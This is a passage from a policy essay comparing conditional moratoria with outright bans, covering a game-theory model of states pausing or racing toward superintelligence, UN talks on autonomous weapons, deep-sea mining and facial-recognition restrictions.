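Even so, Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, usually at the expense of smaller rivals. Making the wait shorter or easier to end would not answer his complaint, which is about who benefits. The milder proposals have gained support among company leaders but have not yet persuaded the US government, whose companies matter most.

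### When a state would choose to stop

Many critics think any moratorium is hopeless because each country would gain by breaking it. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that an American halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues test this reasoning in a game-theory paper from May 2026. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute.

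The model has two rival states. Each may pause, or race and accept a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Racing also makes it more likely to win. Each state's payoff depends on the outcome:

- 1 for winning safely;
- 1 − *W* for losing while the winner stays safe, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser shares everything) to 1 (the loser gets nothing);
- −*C* for a catastrophe, whichever state caused it.

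A state whose rival pauses does best to pause too if

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1

Here *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both behave alike, and *B* is the advantage from racing. *B* equals 0.15 divided by the uncertainty about the technology, so racing helps most when a small lead is decisive. If the rival is racing, a state still does best to pause if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W* / 0.15) × (e^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1

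For evenly matched rivals, these formulas give the following thresholds.

| Situation | *C* above which a mutual pause is stable | *C* above which a state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (*W* = 0.7), low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. Roussel and colleagues also describe a case in which the leader pauses and the weaker state races to catch up. Under the top row's assumptions, this happens at a *C* of 2 if the leader would have an 88 per cent chance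 of winning an even contest.

Somebody who expects extinction would put *C* far above 8.9, and in the model a pause would then be the better choice. But the thresholds depend heavily on the 15 per cent risk. If a government thought racing brought the same advantage with only a 1 per cent risk, the thresholds in the top row would rise to about 38 and 171. The paper's own version reduces the advantage along with the risk, which keeps the thresholds much lower. A campaigner facing that government would gain more by changing its view of the danger than by improving the exit clause.

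The model does support a conditional halt in one respect. When both states pause, one of them still eventually wins the prize safely, so a "pause" in this model is a moratorium whose safety condition is certain to be met. A permanent ban would remove the prize as well as the danger, so a state would need a stronger reason to join. If Roman Yampolskiy is right that nobody can ever control a superintelligence, the model's payoff for pausing is too high.

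Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. Since then Trump has rejected international governance of AI, which suggests the trend is less steady than they argue. The model has only two players, who choose once and cannot cheat in secret. Roussel and colleagues expect more players would make a pause harder.

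### Autonomous weapons at the UN

The killer-robot campaign has had longer to turn support into law than the campaign to halt frontier AI. In 2020 Human Rights Watch counted 30 countries that had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, though China wanted to ban only their use. Six years later Stop Killer Robots ran the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A binding instrument can contain rules as well as bans, so the broader demand may have attracted states that would not have supported a total ban. But the wars in Ukraine and Gaza may also have affected support, and the two totals count different commitments.

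The 98 states could not start negotiations. Løvold, whose newsletter favours a treaty, covered the five-day review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva in November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

By Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed on. Delegates had offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared that would mainly restate existing law, though few people seemed to know what the term meant. The majority kept making concessions to Russia and the United States. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions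 and restrictions".

Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. States will now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but they have not settled its legal force.

It is hard to blame the failure to open negotiations on an absolute demand, because the text under discussion already combined prohibitions with restrictions, and Russia would not accept talks about either. The conditional moratorium that Christof Heyns proposed in 2013 had done no better, as states never adopted it as a common policy.

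The consensus rule explains more, because the conference would probably have agreed to negotiate under majority voting. But the same forum adopted a categorical ban on blinding lasers by consensus in 1995. Few armies thought they needed lasers designed to blind people, whereas several see autonomous weapons as essential to future wars. Russia and the United States therefore had a military reason to block negotiations, and the consensus rule allowed them to do so.

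States could negotiate outside the Convention, as they did for landmines. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the mine ban despite its absolute wording, but Russia, China and the United States stayed out. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way could attract many countries and establish a norm, but the armies that most want the weapons would still be free to use them.

### Deep-sea mining

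Governments have had a choice between the two demands in deep-sea mining. Companies want to collect lumps of metal-rich rock from the Pacific floor, several kilometres down, and scientists know little about what lives there. The International Seabed Authority, set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, controls mining outside national waters.

By late 2025 about forty states wanted to stop or delay this mining. France appears to have been the only one to call for an outright ban, which President Macron did in November 2022. The others asked for a moratorium or a "precautionary pause", typically until scientists understand the damage and the Authority has adequate rules. Brazil wanted the halt to last at least ten years.

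A score of one to nearly forty looks like strong evidence that conditions attract governments, but several things besides the condition could explain it.

Seabed mining is governed by a treaty that favours a pause over a permanent ban, and superintelligence has no such treaty. The Convention calls seabed minerals the "common heritage of mankind" and created the Authority partly to organise their extraction. A permanent ban would abolish much of the Authority's purpose, but a state that wants a pause can argue that the Authority is doing its duty to protect the sea.

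States that favoured a moratorium on deep-sea mining also had an alliance to join. Palau and Fiji launched it in June 2022, and nobody built a comparable one for a ban. Even France has worked with the moratorium group, and Macron called for a moratorium at an ocean conference in Nice in 2025. Some governments may have chosen whichever label their neighbours were using.

Many of these countries also give up little by supporting the pause, because they have no seabed mining industry. But Germany and France both sponsor exploration contracts with the Authority, so they are giving something up.

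By the end of 2025 the pause still had no legal force, because the Authority had not adopted a moratorium. The forty countries in the coalition made up about a quarter of its members. In April 2025 Trump ordered American officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. The Authority could not stop the United States, which had never joined the Convention. The condition may well have helped to build the coalition, but, as with whaling, the government keenest to go ahead could act outside the system.

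### Facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in a picture with a database of known faces. In June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd and protests spread across the United States, three large companies restricted their facial recognition products within four days of each other.

| Company | Promise in June 2020 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, with no end date | In 2023 it won a British government contract for a biometric system that included face matching, and said this was not general-purpose |
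| Amazon | To stop police using its software for one year | In 2021 it extended the halt until further notice |
| Microsoft | Not to sell to American police until a national law based on human rights was in force | Congress had passed no such law by the end of 2025 |

IBM's promise had no end date, but it was not obviously the strongest of the three, since much depended on what IBM meant by "general-purpose". Amazon later made its fixed-term halt open-ended. Microsoft's condition depended on Congress, which did not act.

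Many campaigners wanted governments to ban facial recognition outright, at least for the police. San Francisco banned its city agencies from using it in 2019, and other American cities followed. Some bans did not last. New Orleans passed one in 2020 and loosened it in 2022, when officials were worried about crime. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to prohibit live facial recognition in public places, but the final AI Act lets police use it in some cases, such as searching for a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack.

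These cases don't allow a fair comparison of moratoria and bans. The companies were limiting their own sales, while the cities were limiting their own police. Floyd's murder put pressure on the companies and the cities at the same time. Police departments could also buy from specialist firms such as Clearview AI, so the large companies gave up little revenue and did not end police use of facial recognition. The cities that passed bans were probably already more suspicious of police surveillance.

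Two American states wrote moratoria on facial recognition into law. California barred police from using it with body cameras for three years from 2020, and the legislature did not renew the law when it expired. New York made its moratorium conditional, suspending facial recognition in schools in December 2020 until the state had studied it and the education commissioner had made a decision. The study, published in 2023, concluded that the risks might outweigh the benefits. The commissioner then banned the technology in schools but let districts decide about other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers.

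The New York moratorium worked much as its drafters intended, although the evidence led to a permanent ban rather than permission. It specified the study required and the official who would decide. Schools could also manage without the technology, and no rival state would have gained an advantage by installing it first.
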